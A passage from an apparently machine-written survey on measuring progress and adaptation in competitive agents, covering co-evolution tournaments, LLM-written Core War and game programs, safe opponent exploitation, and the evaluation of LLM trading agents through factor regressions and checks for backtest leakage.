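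Stanley and Miikkulainen applied this to simulated robots that gather food and then try to collide with an opponent that has less energy. They compared each pair of robots over 288 games, playing 144 food arrangements from both sides. In 13 runs of 500 generations, the list grew to between 11 and 19 dominant strategies, averaging about 15. A list of 15 needs at most 7,500 comparisons in a run, while comparing every pair of the 500 champions would take 124,750.

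They also argue that counting victories in a master tournament can rank agents in the wrong order. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. This is a fair objection to the count, but the full table of pairwise results would still include B's win over A.

In a dominance tournament, a tiny improvement adds one strategy to the list, and so does a huge one, so 19 dominant strategies in one run don't necessarily mean more progress than 11 in another. To compare runs, Stanley and Miikkulainen played a strategy from one run against the list from another and recorded how far up the list it could win. A strategy that beats the first 13 of 15 scores 86.7%. Miconi and Channon add that the list leaves out most of what happened in a run, including some strategies that may be able to beat the current dominant one.

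### Opponents from an independent run

An agent that beats all its ancestors may only have learned to beat that particular family, so Miconi and Channon also tested their champions against champions from a separate run. They took 50 champions from each of the four populations in two runs and counted how many of the 150 in the other three populations each one beat. Two champions, from about generations 340 and 360, beat almost all 150. Others from the same population, from about generations 110 and 280 to 300, had also beaten every opponent in their own run, but they lost to many champions from the other run, so their totals were much lower.

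An earlier experiment by Nolfi and Floreano supports the same conclusion. They trained some predator and prey robots against all past champions and others against only recent ones. The first group was better at beating its own ancestors but, in some circumstances, lost to the second group. Simione and Nolfi attribute these losses to the robots overfitting to the archive of past champions, which tends to contain only a few kinds of opponent.

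Opponents from independent training runs are a better test of an agent than its own ancestors, but they may still share its weaknesses if they were trained with the same method. For example, the ring attack on KataGo also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

### Long-term progress in predators and prey

Simione and Nolfi evolved 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots in simulation for 150,000 generations, and repeated the experiment five times. A predator's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if it catches the prey sooner. The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

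In their main algorithm, ten robots evolve for 100 generations against ten opponents from the other population. The algorithm then tests them against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 robots from the old population and the newcomers combined. This removes changes that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the rest. The leagues in the previous section use frozen past versions for a similar purpose.

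The predators' score against prey of their own generation fell over the run, although the predators were improving:

| | Prey of generation 10,000 | Prey of generation 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Predators of generation 10,000** | not given | about 0.10 |
| **Predators of generation 150,000** | about 0.60 | about 0.25 |

Against the final prey, the old predators would have scored 0.10 and the final predators score 0.25, so the predators' agent part is +0.15. The pool part for the final predators is −0.35. The predators' score fell because the prey improved more than the predators did.

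Simione and Nolfi found that historical progress, meaning significantly better performance against some earlier opponents than against current ones, continued until generation 130,000 for predators and 140,000 for prey. To measure global progress, they tested each generation against the final opponents. The last significant improvement over earlier generations came at generation 80,000 for predators and 120,000 for prey, though with only five runs the test could easily miss small later improvements. A plain algorithm without the filtering step produced almost no significant progress of either kind, even though its robots kept changing.

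The test against the final generation is a fairly weak measure of global progress, because those opponents come from the same lineage. Simione and Nolfi therefore also matched robots from different algorithms. Predators from the main algorithm scored higher against prey from the plain algorithm than against prey from separate runs of their own algorithm. The predators were the same in both comparisons, so the difference shows that the main algorithm's prey were harder to catch. The same test with the main algorithm's prey showed that the algorithm's predators were also better at catching prey.

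### Four algorithms compared

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four algorithms on a similar predator and prey task, with ten runs each and 75 billion simulation steps per run. The researchers chose one champion predator and one champion prey from the end of every run. They then played all 40 predators against all 40 prey, so that most opponents came from independent runs:

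| Algorithm | Opponents in training | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple archive | Past champions, chosen at random | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Pruned archive | Up to 25,000 past champions, with inferior ones removed | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Shared archive | Past champions from ten populations evolving in parallel | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Ten strong current opponents, followed by a check against all 80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

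The generalist algorithm is a version of Simione and Nolfi's. All four algorithms made global progress in the long run, but only the generalist improved in every phase of the master tournament. Its final robots did better the older their opponents were across all ten phases, while with the simple and pruned archives this held only for the four most recent phases. Keeping an archive of past champions therefore does not guarantee steady improvement.

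The differences between the generalist and each of the others were statistically significant, but the study covers one task and comes from the research institute that developed the generalist method. Even the generalist method's champions had specific weaknesses. One strong predator spun on the spot and never attacked when it faced a prey that moved back and forth in a particular way.

### Digital Red Queen

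Kumar and colleagues used human-written warriors, the programs that compete in Core War, as the outside test in their experiments. Warriors that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without any evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. Picking the best of eight attempts against each human opponent produced a set of warriors that together beat 22.1%.

The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of rewriting and selection against each of 294 human warriors separately. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human ones outright. As noted earlier, the whole set beat or tied 283 of the 294, while a single warrior beat or tied about 28%. The 283 includes every opponent that at least one evolved warrior beat or tied, and the set has a warrior trained against each opponent. To get that result, a player would need to know the opponent in advance and pick the right warrior. The 28% is the better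 estimate of how one warrior would do against unfamiliar opponents.

In the second experiment, each new warrior had to defeat its predecessors. Kumar and colleagues ran this 96 times from different starting warriors and tested the resulting warriors against the same 317 human-designed ones. The share that a warrior could beat or tie, which they call its generality, rose over the rounds. Because the human-designed warriors never changed, the rise measures only the evolved warriors' own progress. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-designed ones outright.

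Training against a long history is probably not the only reason generality rose. It also rose when each new warrior faced only the latest champion. That version still started each search from all the earlier champions, so it kept some of their abilities in another way. The clearest benefit of a longer history was a 77% drop in three-way cycles when warriors trained against up to ten past champions instead of one.

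Warriors from different runs also had increasingly similar results against the human opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. The convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs.

### Comparing whole populations

The 294 specialists were strong as a set but weak individually, so neither their collective nor their individual strength alone describes them well. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed relative population performance, a measure for comparing two sets of agents. This measure rose from 6% to 62% in the AlphaStar tests as the researchers added exploiters.

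To compare populations A and B, the evaluator makes a payoff matrix with A's agents as rows and B's as columns. Each entry M(i, j) is the row agent's win probability minus 50%. Two players then choose agents without seeing each other's choice, one from A and one from B, and both use their equilibrium mixtures p and q. The relative performance of A over B is the row player's expected result:

v(A, B) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i × M(i, j) × q_j

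A positive value means that A has a mixture that wins on average against anything B can field.

For example, let B contain R and P, and let A contain R, P and S. A's best mixture plays P two thirds of the time and S one third. Against R it wins 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 10% = 63.3%, and against P it wins 2/3 × 50% + 1/3 × 90% = 63.3%, so the relative population performance of A over B is +13.3 points. The plain average of the six results is 50%, which would suggest no progress. The newest agent, S, also averages 50% against B and usually loses to R, but adding it made A stronger because it usually beats P. Extra copies of R or P in either population would not change the value.

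The measure is also biased towards showing progress. A population that keeps all its old agents can always use the same mixture as before, so it can never score below zero against its earlier self.

Li and colleagues plotted relative population performance during the training of JiangJun, a xiangqi program. It rose sharply at the start and then stayed above zero except at 13,000 and 14,000 training steps. They conclude that the population was improving without cycling. But when JiangJun adds an agent to the population, it removes only the agent with the least weight in the equilibrium. If the comparison is with the population a short time earlier, a value of at least zero is therefore almost guaranteed, and only its size is informative.

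The evidence that xiangqi agents cycle is also thin. Li and colleagues found three versions of a self-play program that beat one another in a circle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. If the 54% came from only about 100 games, it could easily be luck.

Results against an unchanging outside opponent are easier to interpret. JiangJun's win rate against a separate self-play program based on AlphaZero rose from 60% after 227,000 training steps to 85% after 726,000. Because the opponent stayed the same, the increase reflects JiangJun's improvement, although only against that opponent.

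## Measuring how fast an agent adapts

Comparing last year's agent with this year's shows how much it has improved, but not how quickly it would adapt if its opponents changed. There is a good case for treating that speed as the capability that lasts, because any particular strategy loses value once opponents learn to beat it, while the ability to switch stays useful whatever they do next. In the four-strategy example, R went from first place to last when the field moved to P, while even an agent that was slow to switch strategies kept most of its score.

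There are three objections to measuring how fast an agent adapts. First, a player with an equilibrium strategy doesn't need to adapt. G never scores below 50%, so faster learning could only raise its score against weak opponents. Second, speed is relative too. If every player learns twice as fast, the scores may not change, which is the Red Queen effect again. Third, an agent can learn quickly in one game and hardly at all in another, so it may have no general speed to measure. Evaluators should therefore measure adaptation alongside an agent's starting strength and worst-case performance, and report it separately for each domain.

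### Adaptation curves

An adaptation curve shows how an agent's score against a stated set of opponents changes as the agent uses up a budget, such as matches, tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) or hours. Its most important features are where it starts, how much budget the agent needs to reach a chosen score, and where it levels off.

Suppose agent A always scores 60%, while agent B scores 30% for its first 40 matches against a new field of opponents and 70% after that. B averages 54% if the field changes every 100 matches and 62% if it changes every 200. The two agents tie if it changes every 160 matches, and B is better if it changes less often. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often the field changes before deciding whether B adapts fast enough.

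The curve means little unless the evaluator fixes these conditions:

- **Experience:** the number of matches, and whether the agent sees only the result or a full replay.
- **Computing:** the tokens, processing time and hours the agent may use between matches.
- **Starting point:** the program, notes and examples the agent begins with.
- **The version that counts:** the latest one, or the best so far. A best-so-far curve can never fall, so it hides changes that made the agent worse.

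The evaluator should also run a copy of the agent that isn't allowed to learn, since luck or an easier draw of opponents can raise scores.

Agents can improve against one opponent without getting better in general. *PillagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of team contests in the video game Minecraft, measures both kinds of improvement. An agent plays five episodes against one built-in opponent, and the researchers save what it has learned. Starting from that saved state each time, the agent then plays a sixth episode against each built-in opponent. The researchers' own agent adapted strongly to the opponent it had practised against, and some of what it learned also helped against the others.

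### Climbing an archive of human programs

The most detailed recent test of this kind is AAArena, which Yang and colleagues built from 12 competition games and 1,920 archived human programs that serve as opponents. The AI agent reads the rules, writes a program that plays, and revises it after seeing results. Each run starts from a basic program, and the agent can read the code of one human entry, ranked 40th.

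The agent can test its program against up to 128 opponents of its choice, at most eight at a time, and gets detailed replays of those matches. It can also request up to 16 evaluations against the whole archive, which return a rating, a rank and the result against each opponent. A run ends early if the agent reaches first place, and otherwise its best evaluated version counts.

Yang and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it, three times each, and reported the median:

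| Game | Programs in the archive | Rank of Opus 5.5 | Best rank among the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1 | 3 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1 | 1 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 1 | 2 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 1 | 1 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 | 10 |
| Dorado | 323 | 2 | 2 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 | 18 |
| LOTA | 200 | 15 | 22 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 | 6 |

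No model came first in the other six games. Yang and colleagues link this to rule length, because models topped five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. The number of archived programs could explain the pattern equally well, since a larger field is more likely to contain a very strong entry. The six games that a model topped have at most 170 archived programs, while five of the other six have at least 191.

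The budgets limited the number of matches but not the amount of computing. GPT-6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each came first in four of the 12 games, but GPT-6 Sol used 260 million tokens over all 12 and GLM-5.3 used 901 million. Opus 5.5 used 737 million. A company paying for the tokens would therefore prefer GPT-6 Sol to GLM-5.3.

### Plateaus and regressions

Yang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3's 12 runs. Four reached first place and stopped early. Five improved overall, although some revisions made the program worse. Three, in Generals, Miracle and LOTA, improved at first and then stalled.

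The run in Dorado, a game of mining gold and upgrading heroes, shows how uneven progress can be. These are the steps at which the program set a new best:

| Full evaluation | Rank | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | Keep mining, and attack only a weakened base |
| 4 | 35 | Defend with every hero when the threat is serious |
| 8 | 29 | Stop counting dead miners and spread the others out |
| 9 | 18 | Send fewer heroes to the same mine |
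| 10 | 14 | Track when each mine is open |
| 11 | 3 | Spend upgrades on two main heroes |
| 16 | 2 | Counterattack only after sustained aggression |

The agent gained more places in evaluations 9 to 11 than in the rest of the run. It also tried a team of four heroes and using one special ability more freely, which dropped the program to 46th and 43rd place. It then restored its best version. It could do this because it could test each change against the whole field before the change counted. A trader or network defender can rarely do that, so a latest-version curve better shows how an agent would perform in those roles.

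Continuing four of the weaker runs to three times the original number of matches and evaluations didn't help much. The Generals and LOTA runs didn't improve at all, while the Miracle run rose from 26th to 19th and the AntWar2 run from 9th to 6th.

### Choosing opponents to learn from

The researchers also compared four ways of picking the 128 practice opponents, using GLM-5.3 on three games. The agent could choose for itself, climb a ladder from the 30th-ranked program upwards, draw opponents at random, or play only the top four. Playing only the top four gave the worst result in all three games, likely because an agent learns little from losing every match badly. Random opponents were also worse than the agent's own choices. The ladder did slightly better than the agent's own choices on Pacman and AntWar, and slightly worse on Miracle.

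The small differences are probably noise. The Pacman result for agent-chosen opponents was 2097 in this test, but 2704 in another test that appears to have used the same settings. That 607-point gap is about twenty times the ladder's lead on Pacman. The finding about replays is more convincing because the agent did worse in all three games when it saw only whether it had won, and on Pacman it finished 11th instead of first.

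Yang and colleagues also had the agent study replays of matches between human programs, while it played no matches of its own beyond the full evaluations. It reached 15th on Miracle, compared with 26th in the main run, and they suggest that other players' experience can help an agent get past a plateau. The evidence is thin, because an agent using its own matches in the replay test also reached 15th on Miracle.

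### Opponents that answer back

The archived programs can react during a match, but nobody rewrites them between matches. Testing against this frozen archive therefore can't show whether an agent would notice a change in a rival, or keep its lead after rivals had studied its program. Yang and colleagues also point out that their agents received full evaluations while improving, so the results don't measure performance against unseen opponents. They plan to add populations that change.

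*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) uses a simple rock-paper-scissors bot that adapts to the player. After each round, the player can repeat their move, switch to the move that beats it, or switch to the move that loses to it. The bot counts how often the player does each, predicts the most common choice, and plays whatever beats that. Suppose the counts are 40, 35 and 25. The bot predicts a repeat, so a player who always switches to the losing move wins 15 rounds in a row. By then that choice has also been counted 40 times, so the player has an even chance in the 16th round and loses every round after that. Against a frozen copy of the bot, whose counts never changed, the same strategy would win every round.

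One compromise is to change the opponents at known moments. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tests candidate programs against one fixed opponent until they stop improving. It then confirms the best candidate in a separate tournament, freezes it, and uses it as the next fixed opponent. An evaluator could measure an adaptation curve for each period between changes, although the opponents would still not respond to the agent during that period.

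*AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes the hidden rules of an environment during a test. It found that current language-model agents are still limited at exploring and revising their beliefs. This is evidence about how well agents notice change, but unlike an opponent, the environment doesn't try to outwit them.

### Revising code between rounds

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025), both sides adapt. Two models each maintain a program for a game such as poker or simulated tank combat. Before each of 15 rounds, a model has up to 30 steps to edit its program, and after the round it receives the match logs. It remembers nothing else from earlier rounds unless it has written notes into its files. The researchers ran 1,680 such tournaments with eight 2025 models across six games.

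Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rating, and its win rate rose over the rounds while GPT-5's fell. Both sides were revising their programs, so these curves show only which model improved faster.

The researchers conclude that even strong models recover poorly from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. That drop is weak evidence of poor recovery, because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. For example, if a program that never changes wins 90% of rounds against three quarters of its opponents and 10% against the rest, it wins 70% overall and 30% after a loss. The figures therefore fit a model that doesn't adapt, but they also fit a model and an opponent that adapt at the same speed. Playing the model's unrevised program against the same opponents would distinguish these explanations.

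The researchers' review of the models' work is better evidence of a problem. GPT-5 judged that, in more than 65% of rounds, every model except the two Claude Sonnets made edits that nothing it had seen justified. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in most rounds. In a separate test, the researchers let three models read the opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 read it in 13% of rounds and its win rate rose by 7.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. These were 2025 models, and AAArena's results suggest that newer ones revise programs much better, although the games and rules differ.

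### Adapting within a match

Repeated rock-paper-scissors tests adaptation on a shorter timescale. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a benchmark with 43 hand-written bots, mostly from two competitions in the early 2000s. They range from a bot that always plays rock to ones that predict an opponent's moves from its history. Each match lasts 1,000 throws, scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

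The researchers report an agent's average result against the 43 bots and the most that any one bot wins from it, then subtract the second from the first. The second figure is a rough estimate of exploitability. In March 2026, Hennes, Li and colleagues, in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, tested newer models on the same bots:

| Player | Average result | Largest loss to any bot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
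| Greenberg, a hand-written competition winner | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Neural network trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model predicting the next throw | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Gemma 3 27B, used in the same way | 193 | 67 | 126 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, revised when they lost | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved by an evolutionary search | 51 | 25 | 25 |
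| Random throws | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The 9 for random throws comes from sampling error. Greenberg keeps many predictors of its opponent and uses the counter-strategy that would have done best so far. None of the newer players matched it, but neither study included the frontier models of late 2026.

The average result over a whole match reflects both how fast an agent adapts and how well it plays once it has adapted. In a 1,000-throw match, an agent that breaks even for 300 throws and then wins every throw scores 700, the same as one that steadily gains 0.7 points per throw from the start. Plotting points per throw over the course of the match would show the difference.

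The trained network's result also depends on having trained against the same bots. A similar network without the copy of itself scored about 220 against the bots it had trained on. When the researchers trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other ten, it scored only 120 to 130, so a test of adaptation also needs held-out opponents.

### Scoring each decision

Game results are a noisy measure of adaptation because a bad decision sometimes wins. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) scores every decision instead. It tests three small open-weight models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five games with hidden information: two miniature poker games, Liar's Dice, a bidding game called Goofspiel, and a tiny board game in which players can't see each other's pieces. The opponents were a bot that always bets, a trained bot, a near-equilibrium player, and a player designed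 to respond to what it infers about the model's hidden state.

At each decision, the researchers also asked the model, in a separate request, what it believed the opponent was holding. They measured the error as the share of probability the model would have to move to match the correct belief about an equilibrium opponent. The models' error was 25% to 29%, which is better than spreading the probability evenly (about 35%) but worse than never updating the initial odds (17% to 18%). The models chose a best response to their own stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. Part of the mismatch between beliefs and moves may come from the wording, because the question about beliefs described the opponent as unexploitable and the request for a move didn't.

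Scoring against an equilibrium is a poor way to measure adaptation, since a move that correctly exploits a weak opponent counts as an error. Kingston and colleagues therefore gave each model a summary of earlier hands in its prompt and tested whether it did better in the second 1,000 hands than in the first 1,000. The results were inconclusive for all 30 combinations of model, game and amount of memory.

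To check the test, they ran a program that was certain to adapt, because it counted the opponent's visible actions and recalculated its best response every 50 hands. It also showed almost no gain. In 18 of 20 pairings of game and opponent, the difference between the two halves was at most 0.04 points per hand.

One reason is that the program learned too early for the test to detect. Against the always-betting bot in the smaller poker game, it earned 0.14 per hand in the first 100 hands and 0.34 afterwards. If the whole jump came at hand 100, the first half would average 0.32 and the second 0.34, so the test would show a gain of 0.02 instead of 0.20. The other reason is that the program ignored the opponent's hidden cards. Against the near-equilibrium player in the larger poker game, there was little to exploit, and the program's average result fell from −0.09 to −0.26 as it acted on a misleading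 model. The flat results for the language models therefore don't show that they can't adapt. A better test would use shorter blocks of hands, especially at the start, and include a program that adapts well as a benchmark.

### Exploiting a weak opponent and staying safe

An agent that adapts to one opponent usually becomes easier for another to beat. In the four-strategy example, an agent that meets an R player can stay with G, switch to P, or mix them:

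| Share of P, with G for the rest | Score against R | Worst score against any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 50% |
| One eighth | 59.4% | 49.4% |
| Half | 72.5% | 32.5% |
| All | 90% | 10% |

An agent that plays P an eighth of the time gets an eighth of the possible gain over G, and is less than 2% as exploitable as one that always plays P. Beyond that point, exploitability grows much faster.

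*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. In large games nobody knows an exact equilibrium, so Jeary and Turrini instead guarantee at least the worst-case result of the agent's own approximate strategy.

The restricted Nash response is a standard way to balance exploiting an opponent with being hard to exploit. The agent assumes that the opponent plays according to a model of its past play with probability p and plays freely otherwise, then finds the equilibrium of that altered game. The agent plays an ordinary equilibrium when p = 0 and a best response to the model when p = 1. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that for some values of p, the agent is much less exploitable than the best response and gives up only a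 little profit. In Leduc poker, Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) found that against one flawed opponent, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

Li and Huang's own method starts from an equilibrium and adapts in four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. It treats a habit as real only when the confidence interval for its frequency lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency.
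3. It calculates a restricted response to the habits it has confirmed.
4. It calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and uses it only if the loss is within a limit set in advance.

A mistaken model of the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the expected loss per hand above the limit. Against 24 scripted opponents, the method eventually gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for proof of profit before exploiting fully. A method that immediately played the best response to its early model lost 0.66 chips per hand against one opponent.

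Safety also slows adaptation. Suppose an opponent bets 15 percentage points too often in one kind of situation. With an ordinary 95% confidence interval, it takes about 400 observations of that situation to show that the excess is above the 10-point margin. Li and Huang's method needs more, because they use wider intervals to allow for repeated checks. In a larger version of the game, their method confirmed few habits in short matches. The exact check in the last step also works only in games small enough to solve.

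Some of the delay is unavoidable. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) describes a theoretical limit for players who see only the payoff of the move they made. If such a player never falls more than a fixed amount behind one safe move, then in the worst case it misses gains from another move that grow in proportion to the length of the match. It has to try the risky move to learn its payoff, and each try can lose ground. Two agents with the same rising score may therefore be taking very different risks, so an evaluator should plot exploitability next to the score on an adaptation curve, by freezing the agent at several points and searching for the best response to it each time.

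## Measuring skill in financial markets

Traders deal with strangers whose strategies they can't see, and each trading day happens only once. An evaluator therefore has no saved pool of opponents and can't build a payoff matrix.

Investing is a contest once the evaluator subtracts the market's return from each investor's, because the remaining gains and losses add up to zero before costs. Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 and return 10% in a year. Index funds, which hold every share in proportion to its value, own $60 of them and earn $6. Active investors own the other $40 and earn the remaining $4, which is also 10%. If one of them makes $1.60 on $10, the others make only $2.40 on their $30, or 8%. The first investor's extra 60 cents over the market return equals the others' shortfall. After costs, active investors as a group fall behind index funds, because they pay more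 for research and trading.

The economist William Sharpe made famous the argument that active investors as a group earn the market return before costs. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that this assumes a market whose contents never change. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers revise their lists, so even index funds have to trade, and active investors can profit from trading with them. Sharpe's result is therefore an approximation. It also covers all active investors together, so professional funds or AI agents could beat the market on average if individual investors trailed it by enough.

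The market return is a convenient benchmark because anyone can get close to it by buying an index fund. But it is the average result of whoever is trading that year, so beating it by two percentage points is harder when the other traders are better.

### Exposure and alpha

A trader can beat the market in a given year without choosing well. A portfolio that is half in cash loses less when prices fall and gains less when they rise. Evaluators remove such effects with a regression, which finds the formula that best fits the trader's daily returns. The version in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* is

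r − c = α + b₁M + b₂S + b₃G + b₄W + e

Here r is the trader's return on a given day and c is the return on Treasury bills, which stand for cash. The four factors are:

- M, the market: a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, minus Treasury bills
- S, size: small companies minus the S&P 500 fund
- G, growth: the Nasdaq 100 index minus the S&P 500 fund
- W, momentum: shares that have recently done well minus shares that have done badly

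Each b is an exposure, which measures how strongly the trader's return moves with that factor. A trader with b₁ = 0.5 tends to gain 0.5% when the market gains 1%. The term e is the day's unexplained noise, and α (alpha) is the average return left over after accounting for the factors. Evaluators usually state alpha per year.

Suppose Treasury bills pay 4% in a year when the market returns 16%, and a trader whose only exposure is to the market, with b₁ = 0.5, returns 12%. The trader earned 8 points more than Treasury bills. The market exposure accounts for 6 of those points, half of the market's 12-point lead over Treasury bills, and the other 2 are alpha. The trader showed some sign of skill despite returning less than the market.

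In 2022, the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, while agents running GPT-5.6 Luna in simulated trading of that year lost an average of 3.7%. The agents lost less because they kept much of their money out of the market, with a market exposure of 0.29. Their alpha was negative, at −3.0% a year.

Alpha depends on which factors the evaluator includes in the regression. If a trader profits from a factor that the evaluator left out, the profit shows up as alpha.

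### Ninety-one runs without a significant alpha

The 2022 figures come from rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three stretches of the US stock market. An agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and headlines and places its orders. The simulator fills them at the next morning's opening price and deducts realistic costs. The study tested six models from four companies, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

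| Return over the period | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 falling market | 2026 rising market |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +40.1% | −12.4% | +11.4% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Best model, average of its runs | +25.4% | +1.4% | +8.1% |
| Worst model, average of its runs | +0.9% | −8.4% | −0.6% |
| Average share of agents' money in stocks | 49% | 44% | 57% |

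(The rows for the models cover runs in which the benchmark hid company names and dates.)

In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return, counting gains and losses by their size. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, also found that market and style exposure explained most of what language-model agents earned on Chinese stocks.

No run had a statistically significant alpha, but the test could reliably detect only very large ones. With about a year of daily returns, a run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2 points, so an estimated alpha would have to be roughly 14% a year to be significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5%, which most investors would be very happy with, would pass the test only about one time in ten. An evaluator would need about 16 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average alpha over all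 the runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a sizeable positive average alpha very unlikely. One model could still have a modest positive alpha despite the negative average.

A year produces only one return but hundreds of decisions, so the study also scored each trade. For each of 9,101 purchases and sales, it compared the stock's return over the next five days with that of the S&P 500 fund. It then replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would be at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. The agents were at the 54th, with about as many runs near the bottom as near the top. The stocks they sold beat the index fund by 0.32% over the next five days.

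The agents were no better at deciding when to be in the market. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak on 19 February and 14% at the low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had only 42%.

In the study, luck alone separated two runs of the same model by 5.2 percentage points on average, when the runs differed only in the random seed (the number that sets a program's random choices). In 2026 the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. If each model's results are averaged over several runs, the typical gap between two equal models shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with ten runs each it would be about 1.6 points. But all ten runs trade on the same days, so averaging reduces only the luck in the model's answers. Reducing the luck of the period requires testing over more periods.

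### How a backtest creates false alpha

A backtest simulates trading on past data. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a company that reports earnings at 16:05 seems to have reported them before the market closed at 16:00. The simulated trader then buys at a price that real traders set without knowing the news.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested one trading rule under two timing assumptions. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat expectations or raised its forecast, and bets against the stock after a miss or a cut. With headlines matched by date and trades made at closing prices, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade on 2026 data (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When the simulator released each headline at its publication minute and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points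 per trade. Nearly all the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines appeared to earn an average of 103.0 basis points under the first method but lost 8.3 under the second.

Memory is another source of false alpha, because a language model may have read about the test period during training. Sury reports in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that the best agents in *Profit Mirage* lost at least half their performance once the test moved past the model's training cutoff. Part of such a drop could come from changes in the market between the two periods.

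Rta-bench-1 tested memory more directly. Given only a company's name and a 20-day window in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed stock movements that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual ones, compared with 0.25 for windows after its cutoff. Yet runs that showed models the real names and dates had no more significant alphas than runs that hid them. The runs with real names and dates returned 1.3 points more on average and also had higher market exposure. So these models remembered the period but didn't trade on what they remembered, though another agent might.

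An evaluator can turn the benchmark's method into a procedure:

1. **Choose the stocks using only information from before the test period.** Rta-bench-1 breaks this rule, because its list contains the largest companies of today. That is why equal amounts of its 56 stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, when the index fund returned 17.2%.
2. **Release each headline at its publication time.** Fill orders at the next price a trader could have got, and charge costs.
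3. **Test the simulator for leaks.** Replace every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, and confirm that nothing the agent saw up to that day changes. The chosen day has to be one on which the agent decides. In a test with 48 planted leaks, this check caught all of them on decision days, but missed 12 when it used fixed days.
4. **Check the model's memory.** Use periods after its training cutoff where possible. Run earlier periods both with real names and with hidden ones.
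5. **Run each model many times, in rising and falling markets.**
6. **Run the regression.** Report the exposures, the alpha and its standard error, beside the results of an index fund and a simple trend rule.
7. **Compare each trade with random alternatives from the same day and sector.**
8. **Record how many versions of the agent were tried.** If a developer tests 20 independent versions with no skill for a year each, the best will show an alpha of about 13% on average, given a standard error of 7.2 points.

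*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 papers on trading with language models. None fully reported the timing of information, the model's possible memory of the period, the choice of stocks, trading costs, or how the researchers had picked the final version. FinMem, a well-known system, used whichever risk setting earned the most during the test itself. FinCon's portfolio pool included only stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so news coverage during the test period affected which stocks the agent could trade. Only four papers gave separate results for at least two kinds of market. A paper may have handled these matters properly without saying so, and the 18 papers aren't a random sample.

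The omissions can change results substantially. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of the TradingAgents system in which the Sharpe ratio (average return above cash, divided by how much returns vary) fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. Short tests are also common. Of ten papers that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 securities, and the advantages reported in earlier studies shrank.

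### Live trading

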